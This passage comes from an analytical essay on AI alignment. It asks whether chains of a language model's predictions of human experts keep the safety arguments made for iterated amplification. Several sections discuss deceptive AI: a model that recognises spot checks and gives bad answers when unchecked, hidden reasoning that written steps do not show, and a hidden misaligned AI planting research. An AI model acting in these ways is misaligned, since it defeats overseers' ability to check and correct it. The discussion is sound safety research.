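| Park and colleagues | Social survey answers, exact matches | 72.8% | 60.4% from demographics alone; 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Choices in economic games, average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.29 | 0.27 from demographics alone; 0.28 from always guessing the average | 0.21 |
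| Peng and colleagues | 164 outcomes in new studies, closeness on a 0–1 scale | 0.748 | 0.734 with no personal information; 0.629 from random answers | Not measured |
| Binz and colleagues | The next choice in an experiment, typical probability given to the actual choice | 64% | 56% for Llama without fine-tuning; 57% for specialised psychological models | Not measured |

The percentages in the last row are conversions of the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.

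The survey result in the first row is impressive because personal information closed about two-thirds of the gap between a demographic guess and the person's own consistency. The same information did not help with the games. Peng and colleagues found that 500 answers per person barely improved accuracy, and that the correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

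Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how closely the new questions were related to the information the model already had about the person. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions, but they estimate that the interviews still stated the answer to about one survey item in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. A question in a chain will usually be less closely related to anything the user can supply about the predicted person. For example, a planner's views on politics and family life are a poor guide to how that planner would price a bus route.

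### From the next answer to two hours of work

Centaur's results come mainly from predicting a real person's next choice, given everything that person did before. In a chain, the model instead predicts each step from its own earlier output.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave unlike that person when it runs on its own. For example, a person might choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out far more often. Halfway through, the machines swap payout rates, and the person switches after a few losses. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on almost every turn if it sees the person's real choices, but if it plays by itself, it will repeat its own first choice and never switch.

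When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices in a game like this, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The ordinary Llama model was worse at predicting single choices but adapted more naturally. The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model, not from people. In a second game, with human data, Centaur failed to show the usual human pattern of exploring more when more turns remain. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's winnings and exploration in the same game were close to people's, so the two groups disagree about how well it plays on its own. Either way, predicting the next choice well doesn't establish that a model can continue realistically from its own choices, and small departures from human behavior can build up over a chain.

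Conversations are a longer test, and the results depend heavily on the measure. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a small model trained to imitate the users of AI assistants. On 600 real conversations, it matched human behaviour 94.0% of the time, against 80.6% for Claude Opus 5. But *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares six simulated users on 351 real sessions, and there the same small model came last with 51 points out of 100, while the best, built on Sonnet 5, scored 70. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated witnesses for training lawyers, warns that a simulator can give convincing single replies and still miss how a person's behaviour varies over a long exchange.

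None of these studies asked a model to reproduce hours of an expert's reasoning, which is what a chain mostly needs. Such a test would be hard to score because there is no single right text to compare with. Two good planners would approach the same problem differently, and so might one planner on two different days. Showing that a model does expert work well would not show that its steps match a person's, since a model can write an excellent transport plan that no planner would have written. The case for the chain's safety depends on its steps being the sort of thing a person would write.

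A chain doesn't need to predict the average opinion of planners to price a bus route. It needs to predict a particular individual only where the answer depends on that individual's values, as when the family decides how much it minds the bus. HCH is stricter because it depends on predicting Hugh specifically. If the predictor substitutes a generic educated adult, the tree may still produce useful work, but its output no longer shows what Hugh would conclude.

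### Predicted people who suspect a simulation

Very accurate prediction creates its own problem because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, the predicted people may work out that they are being simulated. This could happen even if the model doesn't contain a conscious person. If a text would make a real reader suspicious, an accurate prediction of that reader includes the suspicion and whatever the reader would do about it.

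They give the example of running a company by simulating interviews with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that the questions make sense only if somebody is using his answers to run a business, and nobody knows how he would react. Believing that one is in a simulation is harmless by itself, and some real people already believe it. The problem arises when predicted people have evidence of being simulated that their real counterparts lack, and use their answers to influence the world outside. A predicted planner might refuse to continue, plead with whoever is reading, or distort the figures to get a particular result.

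Someone in a stranger situation should be more suspicious that they are being simulated. Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they are being simulated, and then sees something that a simulation would certainly contain but that has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening in reality. The odds become about 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation. If the event instead has a one-in-ten chance in reality, the probability rises only to about 1 in 1,000.

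Small, ordinary requests, such as pricing a bus ticket, are also safer because they are unlikely to make the predicted person question whether the situation is real. A chain still contains clues, such as unexplained notes from colleagues the person has never met and can't telephone. AI alignment researchers are the most likely to recognise the arrangement, and theirs is the work that many supporters of the idea would most like to predict.

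Hubinger and colleagues suggest using conditions that could plausibly occur in the real world. Users can check plausibility more easily when they write the conditions as text than when they impose them through further training. The predictor might also avoid the problem by never letting its predicted people notice anything odd, but that could make the rest of the prediction less accurate. Hubinger and colleagues class the problem as a minor challenge, and their argument is theoretical, not experimental.

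Telling the human the truth can address this problem in HCH and iterated amplification. The human expert in iterated amplification knows what the exercise is for, and Hugh, the human in HCH, can know what his machine is. With a predictor, telling the predicted person the truth also gives the predictor evidence that the document comes from a world with powerful AI, which makes it more likely to predict what an AI author would write.

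### Copying weaknesses as well as strengths

An accurate prediction of a person includes that person's mistakes. If a planner forgets the cost of parking one time in five, the model should also leave it out one time in five, even if it could easily have included it.

An imperfect imitator can do worse than the person it imitates. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, with the pile collapsing the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time, because that matches the person on 5% of attempts. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks successfully, even if slowly, but doing so never matches the person's behavior.

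A pre-trained language model would probably fail less extremely. Its training penalises it for giving too little probability to anything people commonly do, so it can't put all its probability on the collapse. It would give the collapse roughly 5% and put the rest on its best imitation of a quick success. In written work, that imitation might be a proof with the right layout and a confident tone but a step that doesn't follow.

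Present-day models often err in the opposite direction, by knowing too much. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) surveys other work that found the same in simulated pupils and simulated people searching for information. Better personal data doesn't fix this. Park and colleagues used it to roughly halve seven distortions in their simulations, but excessive rationality in the economic games stayed the same.

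Some apparent human weaknesses may come from what the model has read. People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected for them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this default effect strongly in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had read about the well-known version.

Extra knowledge partly helps a chain, since a user wants the right insurance figure and not a typical person's guess. But the step is then no longer what that person would have written, so the user can't vouch for it based on the person's character or limits. Other distortions are only harmful. The simulated users in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* sometimes relaxed their standards for accepting work, which would be a serious fault in a predicted reviewer. Twins also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes in Peng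 and colleagues' studies, so ten predicted reviewers may offer much less than ten independent opinions.

A model that predicts a person's writing also has to match details that nobody needs. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model trained to predict every word must devote some of its capacity to synonyms, grammar and formatting. They expect that share to be small, and suggest specifying the format and tone in the conditions so that the model has less to predict.

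### An expert's best days

A partial remedy is to predict the expert on a good day. This applies the "max human" idea to one person, by asking what they could do under perfect conditions. If the planner forgets the parking only when tired or rushed, the user can describe a rested planner who has the relevant price lists and a free afternoon to do the work and check it.

Demanding a good result makes an AI author more likely, while describing good circumstances makes one less likely. In the illustrative figures for AI authorship, a human author had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the requested document, and the probability of an AI author was about 5%. If the user demands work that this person produces only on their best tenth of days, the human chance falls to 1 in 10,000 and the probability of an AI author rises to about 33%. Describing a quiet afternoon and a good price list lowers the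 probability of an AI author, because both make good work by a human more likely. Saying that the planner slept well also favors a human author, since an AI would gain little from it.

Assuming exceptional work at every step becomes less plausible as the chain gets longer. One good afternoon is ordinary, but if the notes show the same planner having twenty exceptional days in a row, the record becomes hard to believe. It would be more natural to describe steady working conditions and allow some answers to be merely competent.

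Choosing a person's good days also removes only lapses. A well-rested planner will still leave out a relevant tax they have never heard of and share any mistaken belief that the whole profession holds. The model may also only imitate the manner of someone having a good day, as with the supposed ARC report.

Even if the robot imitates only the person's successful attempts, so that knocking the blocks over no longer counts as a match, stacking them slowly doesn't count as one either. Imitation training therefore still doesn't favour the useful behaviour. Christiano's fallback is to reward results, for instance by having someone rate how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. That could get the blocks stacked, but it gives up the simple assurance that the machine never does anything its user wouldn't do.

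## Which safety arguments for iterated amplification carry over?

Iterated amplification has four safety arguments. The first is that the machine never does anything its user wouldn't do. The second is an induction in which safety carries over from each round of training to the next. The third, from Christiano, is that a system willing to accept correction tends to stay that way. The fourth is that people can read the intermediate work. All four assume a live person working with a trained assistant. A chain has neither, so each argument changes. Chains also have their own safety argument, that prediction may be a simpler goal for a model to learn than human preferences.

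### The induction

Call a system safe if it doesn't pursue aims that its users would reject. The induction for iterated amplification is then:

1. The first assistant is safe.
2. If an assistant is safe, a person working with many copies of it is also safe.
3. If the assisted person is safe, a model trained to reproduce that person's answers is also safe.
4. Therefore the assistant is safe after every round.

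Ajeya Cotra's summary of the method, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), adds the condition that any parts of the system that aren't learned, such as search or logic, must also preserve alignment.

A chain without distillation has no training rounds, so it doesn't need the premise about training. The same predictor answers every question, so copying errors can't build up between rounds. The remaining argument is an induction up the levels of a tree. If the bottom answers are what benign people would write, and a benign person who reads safe answers writes another safe answer, then the top answer is safe. This is only a claim about combining safe parts. Cotra's condition becomes more important, because the program that passes questions down the tree and answers back up isn't learned.

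The chain also lacks the repeated inspections found in one version of iterated amplification that Hubinger describes. In that version, the assisted person inspects the new model whenever its training target changes, using tools that look inside the model and inputs designed to make it misbehave. This inspector is always at least as strong as any target the model has learned to imitate, although a deceptive model might still go undetected. The chain's predictor, by contrast, is fully trained from the start and may be far more capable than the people it predicts. A tree of predicted people could inspect it, but that tree would consist of the predictor's own output.

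Hubinger argues that HCH is safe because it consists entirely of humans whose actions developers can control. Developers should therefore be able to ensure that the humans do all the optimising, and that ideas don't become common in the tree merely because they spread easily. Although the user of a chain can describe a careful, well-trained person, they can't train the person whose steps are predicted.

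The user also can't be sure that a step's author is a person. Developers running iterated amplification know who is at the keyboard, but the user of a chain can only infer, with some probability, that a step's author is a benign human. In the illustrative figures for an ordinary request, the risk of a misaligned AI author was about 0.5%. The car tree has 11 questions, so if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such author is about 5.4%. To keep the total below 1% in a tree of 10,101 steps, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

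The risk may not be independent across runs. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a predictor that is unsure whether an AI wrote the text and one that is sure when the user is not. If the predictor is unsure, each run is another draw, and a risk of *p* per run produces a deceptive author after about 1/*p* runs on average. If it is sure, either every run is affected or none is, so extra runs add no risk. They also suggest running each question several times and taking a majority vote, which helps only if one malign answer can't do serious harm by itself.

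### Combining safe parts

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected that safe parts don't generally make a safe whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. Yudkowsky thinks the whole room can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. In the same way, good people could operate the parts of a computer that is running a harmful program. Their goodness wouldn't affect the result, even if they were free to break the rules, because none of them would know what the program was doing.

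Yudkowsky asked Christiano to consider workers who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus, and saw no way except by running an AI they didn't understand.

Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and that he wasn't relying on a general rule about safe parts. He hoped to start with weak agents that aren't optimising for anything harmful, and to combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation. He agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and proposed testing it on simple tasks where the two of them expected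 different results.

This objection applies equally to predicted and real people. It is an especially serious problem for Hubinger's proofs of how much HCH can compute, in which the tree simulates a computer and nobody needs to know what the computation is for. The proofs therefore rely on the kind of decomposition in which the people's good intentions matter least. The car tree is much safer in this respect, because the person at the top understands why each figure is there.

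The user's own program can also introduce harmful optimisation. Suppose it requests 1,000 transport plans and keeps the one that a predicted reviewer rates highest. Even if every planner and reviewer is honest, the program selects for whatever impresses the reviewer, including errors the reviewer can't see. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which a large group of agents evolves whatever wins the most approval from its own members, and he expected the result to manipulate them. A chain has a modest advantage here because its user can find such a selection rule by reading the program.

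### Imitation as a target

The argument from imitation is short:

1. A person does only things that this person would endorse.
2. The model does what the person would do.
3. Therefore the model does only things the person would endorse.

The first premise is too strong, because people do things they later regret. A weaker version, that a decent and careful person won't deliberately do anything terrible, is enough for most purposes.

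Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach because it would avoid what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it's much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory so that it gives off mobile phone signals. Training that rewards solved cubes doesn't rule out such hidden behavior, but exactly imitating a trustworthy programmer would, because the imitation's work would have only the properties that the programmer's work would have.

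Yudkowsky then asked how quickly this protection disappears as the imitation gets worse. The answer depends on the kind of error. If the imitation were known to differ from Christiano only in being slightly less intelligent, Yudkowsky would still largely trust it. If all anyone knew was that people couldn't tell it from a human, he wouldn't trust it at all, because it could have any harmful feature that people can't detect.

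Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he considered it implausible and planned to rely on two other things instead. The first was a smarter overseer with insight into the weaker model's thinking, who could recognise when an action served a harmful purpose. The second was a set of methods for finding situations in which a model would behave very badly, or for showing that there are none. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

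Yudkowsky also argued that accurate imitation is harder than superior performance. For example, it is harder to build a program that plays Go so much like the historical master Shuusaku that scholars can't tell them apart than to build one that beats him. A system that could imitate people faithfully would therefore already be powerful and possibly dangerous, and its developers would have to trust it before the scheme could begin. Christiano accepted the comparison and answered that his imitations could be much worse than perfect. They would "mess up all over the place", but he hoped to prevent their lack of intelligence from producing harmful aims.

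These replies help a chain of predicted steps much less, because it has no overseer that grows stronger each round and no training in which to remove bad behaviour. It therefore depends more on the quality of imitation than iterated amplification does, and Christiano had already judged imitation quality too weak a foundation by itself.

One of Yudkowsky's demands is easier for a chain to meet, because a chain only requires imitating individual people. To take iterated amplification seriously, he wanted reason to believe that an AI could imitate people well enough to preserve their goodness, and that it could then imitate whole systems of imitated people without losing that goodness.

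Hubinger and colleagues point out that pre-training barely penalises a model for saying things people never would, which is the dangerous kind of error here. Suppose a model spends 1% of its probability on answers no human would write and divides the other 99% exactly as people would. Its average loss per answer exceeds a perfect model's by only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, but in a tree of 10,101 steps it would produce about 100 inhuman answers. Training on human approval does penalise such answers, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the narrower range of answers it produces could be a safety advantage.

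### What a formal bound can guarantee

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a mathematical guarantee for imperfect imitation. Earlier guarantees assumed that the learner could restart after a mistake, but this one applies to a learner that cannot restart and can ask the demonstrator, the person it imitates, for help at any time.

The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It considers only the models whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose it is considering two models of a transport planner, and one assigns an 80% probability to the planner including parking while the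 other assigns 70%. The learner includes parking with probability 70% and leaves it out with probability 20%. In the remaining 10% of cases, it lets the planner decide.

Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time and that the true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the learner's initial probability for that model. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. The simulated clients leave when recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes, and none left in any of the 20 runs.

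The main safety result concerns events that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. Suppose such an event has probability *p* over *t* steps with *A* possible actions at each. The probability that it happens with the learner in charge, while the true model is on the shortlist, is at most

*t*²*s* / (ln(*t*²*s* / 27*p*) − 3 ln ln(1 + (*t*²*s*)^(1/3) / (3*p*^(1/3))))³

where *s* = *A*(24/*w* + 12)/α³.

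As *p* approaches zero, so does this bound, but extremely slowly. With ten steps, two possible actions at each step, a generous starting probability of 0.1 for the true model, and α set to 0.01, the bound falls below 100% only when *p* is less than about 1 in 10^1600. Even then, it doesn't cover the up to 10% chance that the true model drops off the shortlist. The theorem shows that safe imitation of this kind is possible in principle, but the bound is much too weak to use as a safety margin. The simulation suggests that the method can work far better than the bound guarantees.

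It also has conditions that a chain doesn't meet. The true demonstrator must be among the learner's models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic, and someone must choose α well without knowing *w*. The environment must respond to an action in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator took it. Most importantly, a live demonstrator must be available to answer questions. A predictor in a chain samples from its single best estimate and never refers a question to the person it predicts, who may not exist.

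A user could still borrow the method by predicting a step under several descriptions of the planner and giving the step to a real planner whenever the predictions disagree. This would bring back some live supervision, but it wouldn't catch errors that the predictor makes under every description.

### Does willingness to accept correction last?

Small errors in imitation could accumulate over many rounds of training. Christiano explains why he expects iterated amplification to correct them in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system helps people discover whether they built it correctly, fix any mistakes and stay in control. His argument is roughly:

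1. A corrigible system with an imperfect picture of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want the picture to improve.
2. It therefore helps to build a successor that serves those preferences better.
3. No single round causes an error large enough to destroy corrigibility.
4. Therefore the series of systems moves closer to what the overseer wants.

Christiano compares keeping a system corrigible to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam. He thinks corrigibility is fairly easy to learn, since a robot doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. A system that cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is more fragile, because a slight difference in values would turn it into an adversary.

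He says the claim mostly applies to situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility can't protect a system against the general unreliability of learned behaviour. Some small changes to a mind would also destroy corrigibility, so developers have to design systems for which such changes are unlikely.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to a chain, because the predictor doesn't design successors or try to satisfy an overseer. If the notes start to read as if an evasive author wrote them, the most accurate prediction is more evasion, even if the user would prefer honesty. The user can ask for a predicted person who welcomes correction, but that person would answer to an employer in the predicted world and wouldn't know about the user.

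The chain instead offers external control. The user can stop between steps, throw away the notes and start again with an unchanged predictor. This helps only if the user notices that something is wrong.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) separates two foundations of Christiano's programme, the goal of building agents that do only what their supervisors would approve of and the use of iterated amplification to build them. Someone could accept the goal and doubt the method. A chain instead keeps the method's division of work into small questions but gives up the approval-directed agent.

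The corrigibility argument has critics even where it does apply. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders can fix the leaks they find, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once they find no more faults on the lake, further testing doesn't help, and they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The essay argues that AI developers lack such a theory, and that training a model on examples of its bad behaviour may hide a fault without removing it. A commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem as it arose and warn its developers. The essay's author agreed that this could happen, but expected many of the changes to be too fast or too messy to catch.

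Some of the dangers described in the essay come from an AI learning from ten large research projects and helping to redesign itself. A fixed predictor does neither, so those dangers don't apply to a chain. But a user would naturally test a chain on questions with known answers and then rely on it for questions without them. If the user rewrites the planner's description until every test looks good, the chain may still have faults on the questions that can't be tested.

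### Work that people can read

In iterated amplification, the assisted person asks sub-questions and receives replies in ordinary language. If the final answer depends on these exchanges, someone who understands them and reads enough of them should be able to find harmful reasoning before anyone acts on the answer.

This argument carries over better than the others because a chain can keep everything that passes between its steps, whereas distillation replaces much of the written work with a direct answer. For example, anyone who doubts the £2,700 in the car tree can look up the three figures behind it.

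Large trees are harder to check. At three minutes per step, one person would need about 505 hours to read 10,101 steps, or nearly 13 weeks of full-time work. If one step is harmful, a reader who checks 100 at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. Even reading every step isn't enough if the harm comes from how the steps combine.

The text of a step is also not a record of the predictor's own reasoning. According to the essay on corrigibility, a language model has to plan ahead to write a paragraph that flows, and can do much of that planning before it produces the next word. A future model might use the same ability to consider the consequences of writing down a thought. The notes in a chain show what the predicted planner wrote, but they don't show whether the predictor was predicting a planner or an AI imitating one. Hubinger and colleagues likewise argue that to trust any step-by-step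 reasoning by a predictor, a user has to know what sort of reasoner the model is predicting at each stage.

Small steps offer some protection against dangerous computation that the model doesn't write down. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a very capable predictor might internally search for a program that solves a problem, then run one that turns out to be misaligned. An aligned agent would try to avoid this, but predicting accurately doesn't require avoiding it. One of their suggestions is to do more of the work in written steps, so that a model can achieve a lot without being able to do such a search between one word and the next.

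### Is prediction a simpler goal?

Hidden computation is most worrying in a deceptive agent, which has some other goal and predicts well during training only because this helps it survive the training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that pre-training is less likely to create such an agent than training a model to satisfy people:

1. Among models that understand the world equally well and perform equally well in training, training tends to favour those whose goals take less information to specify.
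2. Human preferences take a lot of information to specify, so a model with a simple goal and a reason to deceive may be simpler than an honest one.
3. Prediction takes very little, because almost all the difficulty is in understanding the world.
4. Therefore training on prediction gives deception less of an advantage, or none.

A model might also become deceptive gradually, if it learns a rough substitute for the intended goal and then comes to understand its training before the training corrects the substitute. This is less likely when the intended goal is easy to learn. Pre-training also gives a model little reward for understanding its own situation or caring about the distant future. These protections are incomplete, because a good predictor must be able to model people who plan far ahead, and further training could lead the model to use that ability for its own goals.

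Yoshua Bengio has a related hope for his "Scientist AI" programme. According to FAR.AI's summary of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, he observed that the laws of physics can be used to predict outcomes but have no preference among them, and argued that developers should be able to train predictors that don't become agents. His proposal would mark verified facts differently from people's claims. A chain, by contrast, consists entirely of predictions of what people would write.

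On this argument, a chain is in a better position than imitative amplification. Its user gives the predictor each condition as text, so the predictor doesn't have to store a complicated goal such as "answer as this assisted person would". The predictor also doesn't train on its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues consider such training a much bigger departure from pre-training than adding more text from the world.

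The argument has several weak points. The goal of prediction is somewhat more complex than it sounds, because the model also needs some idea of its "camera", the process that turns the world into training text, and must generalise that idea to situations it has never seen. The simplest approach may be to consider every possible source of the data, including simulations, but then whoever the model believes is running a simulation could influence its predictions. A deceptive model might avoid storing a fixed idea of the camera and instead work out whichever one best serves its goal. It would still need a way to measure success at that goal, so Hubinger and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether this measure is simpler than a fixed idea of the camera. They suggest keeping data collection as simple as possible.

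Predictions are also hard to check when the predicted people don't exist, because no record shows what an imaginary planner would have written. This gives a deceptive model more freedom. Modest steps reduce the problem because a user can sometimes give the same task to a real planner. Hubinger and colleagues still advise against relying on spot checks. A deceptive model might recognise them, or give a bad answer on the chance that it won't be checked, and one bad answer might cause a catastrophe.

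A more immediate difficulty is that developers train most widely used models further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible, but uncertain, that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, only of a narrower kind of text. The training might instead create an agent that pursues reward. A complicated condition built into the model could also take more information to specify than a simple deceptive goal, which would undo the advantage of prediction. A penalty that keeps the model close to its pre-trained version is one possible safeguard.

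Hubinger's estimates reflect this difference. He recalls in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that in early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that misalignment arising just from scaling up pre-trained models would be a catastrophic problem, and a 10–15% chance for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects misaligned characters. These are one researcher's judgements, and even 5–10% is a high chance of catastrophe.

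The simplicity argument also concerns only the predictor's goal, and says nothing about the authors it predicts.

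## Can one step's output make later steps predict an AI author?

A predictor that aims only at accurate prediction can still predict the wrong author. In a chain, this risk may change from step to step, because each step's input includes earlier output, which is evidence about who is writing. Hubinger and colleagues argue that feeding a predictor's output back to it makes an AI author increasingly likely, and that this "effectively rules out most factored cognition". Their case is good when the notes contain research that appeared impossibly fast, but much weaker when the notes look like an ordinary week's work.

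### A year of research overnight

Suppose a user asks a predictor for the papers a group of transport researchers will publish over the coming year. A year is short enough that a dangerous AI probably won't appear in the predicted world before the papers are finished. But the user needs two years of ideas, with the second year building on the first. Asking for both years at once would give a dangerous AI twice as long to appear. So the user pastes the first year's predicted papers into a new prompt dated today and asks for one more year.

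The new prompt describes a world in which a year of research has appeared overnight. People might well have done that work in a year, but almost certainly not overnight, so it is now less likely that humans wrote it. A third round would start with two years of unexplained research. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, an essay on the same approach, calls this "importing" research from the future and concludes that it almost guarantees a powerful AI is involved.

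The rival explanation is that a capable, misaligned AI already exists and planted the papers. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI could fake anything the user specifies, so this explanation loses nothing as the papers pile up. Write *a* for its prior probability and *r* for the factor by which each fed-back output is less likely if people wrote it. After *k* outputs,

odds of an AI author = *a* / (1 − *a*) × *r*ᵏ

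With *a* = 0.0001 and *r* = 10, the probability of an AI author is 0.1% after one output, 1% after two and 9% after three. After four, the two explanations are level at 50%, and after five the AI explanation has 91%. The result depends far more on *r* than on the prior:

| Factor lost per output (*r*) | Outputs until level, prior 0.01 | Prior 0.0001 | Prior 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
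| 2 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 48 | 97 | 145 |
| 1.01 | 462 | 926 | 1,388 |

Making the hidden AI a hundred times less likely allows only two more outputs in the top row, but making each output less surprising allows hundreds.

The prior sets a minimum probability, as it does for a single request. This minimum depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns, which may differ from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues expect that it could be quite high by the time such predictors exist, if only because nobody knows what other AI companies have built. They describe a second minimum, set by the probability the predictor assigns to its data coming from a simulation. Giving the prompt an earlier date can lower the first minimum but not the second.

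The researcher johnswentworth measures the limit in bits, where one bit is a halving of probability. Predicting people can safely provide only a limited number of bits, and he expects this to remain true even if someone fixes each known way of going wrong. On the figures above, the limit is about 13 bits, and each tenfold surprise uses more than three of them.

How much of the allowance a user should use depends on the alternatives. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, james.lucassen and evhub (2022) derive a limit: a user should never ask for anything less probable than the odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan succeeds. If the other plan has a 20% chance, its odds are 1 to 4, and the limit is 0.000025. Four tenfold surprises would be just about defensible, since they leave a 50% chance of a human author. Five would leave only 9%. They stress that this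 is an outer limit, and that approaching it would take extraordinary confidence in one's estimates.

### What makes notes suspicious?

Any particular page of notes is extremely improbable, whoever wrote it. A commenter under johnswentworth's essay gives the example of a day-by-day weather sequence, with rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th, rain on the 16th and so on. The whole sequence is very unlikely, but nobody would find it strange, because a hidden AI explains it no better than chance does. The commenter then proposes weather that changes voter turnout in key districts and so gets politicians elected who restrict AI. That sequence might be no less likely, but a predictor could reasonably assign a higher probability to somebody having arranged it.

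So the calculation above holds only if the hidden AI predicts the notes much better than a human author does. james.lucassen and evhub assume that it predicts them almost perfectly, because it has worked out what the user will ask for and arranged things to match. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, questioned this in a comment on their essay. If the AI has to guess and is right only one time in ten, the evidence for a hidden AI is ten times weaker. Jermyn suggested that users choose at random among ten equally good requests.

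Lucassen replied with an example of four helpful events that can't happen together, each with a natural probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, a hidden AI guesses it a quarter of the time, so the odds that an AI is involved double when the event happens. But the user could have asked for "any one of the four", which has a natural probability of 1/2 and also doubles the odds. Randomising therefore gains nothing over asking for something less specific. Jermyn accepted this, though Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on the idea.

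In the car tree, an insurance figure of £700 is hardly evidence of an AI author. A hidden AI might write it to seem harmless, but nearly any competent person would write it too, so its factor is close to 1, below the bottom row of the table. A brilliant new theory of traffic, dated the same morning as the question, might have a factor far above 10.

A chain also probably doesn't become more suspicious just by getting longer. If a coherent predictor gives an AI author a probability of 0.0001 at the top of a document and then writes the rest itself, Bayes's rule requires its later estimates to average 0.0001 over all the ways the document could go. A few continuations look like an AI's work and raise the estimate, while the others lower it slightly. The suspicion in the transport example comes from text the predictor didn't write, namely the user's claim that last year's papers already exist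 today.

This helps to reconcile two parts of Hubinger and colleagues' position. They warn against passing one run's output to another, but they also think that getting good work from a predictor will probably require step-by-step reasoning, and that users can combine it with conditions that favour a human author. A person thinking on paper for an afternoon is an ordinary explanation for a long series of steps.

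james.lucassen and evhub treat the passage of time in the predicted world as a separate risk. If the starting conditions are weak, ten years of predicted history may be fine, but in a thousand years somebody will probably build a misaligned AI. Stronger conditions can delay this. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* suggests a ban on exporting chip designs, which might delay it by a few years, and holds that with a perfect predictor a strict ban on machine learning could delay it by thousands. But less likely conditions use up more of the allowance. A user who needs long serial work therefore has to accept a long predicted period, unlikely conditions or work that appears too quickly. james.lucassen and evhub list how to string runs together at low risk as an open question.

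A third explanation for the notes, and the true one, is that someone is using a language model to write them. Suppose the predictor gives this explanation a prior of 0.01, and that it accounts for the notes as well as a hidden AI does. It becomes as likely as the human explanation after two tenfold surprises. However many more follow, the probability of a hidden AI never rises above about 1%, because the true explanation remains a hundred times more likely. Hubinger and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote but don't find it very reassuring, since the predictor may not think the most likely such model is aligned.

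A model's expectations about AI systems depend partly on how its training text describes them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training models on different mixtures of text and asking what an AI would do in invented situations. The test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. On one set of questions, a model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding stories of badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, while adding stories of well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%, though the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. A predictor that switches to an AI author could therefore be much more or less dangerous depending on its training. Even 9% would be far too high for a long chain, but the questions were designed to elicit misaligned choices, unlike the ordinary steps in a chain.

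### Do models notice who wrote their input?

Real models are not perfectly coherent, and their writing may have features that human writing lacks. A reader who notices these gains a little evidence from every page, even without suspicious dates. If a feature favoured an AI author by 10% at each step, the two explanations would become equally likely after about 97 steps.

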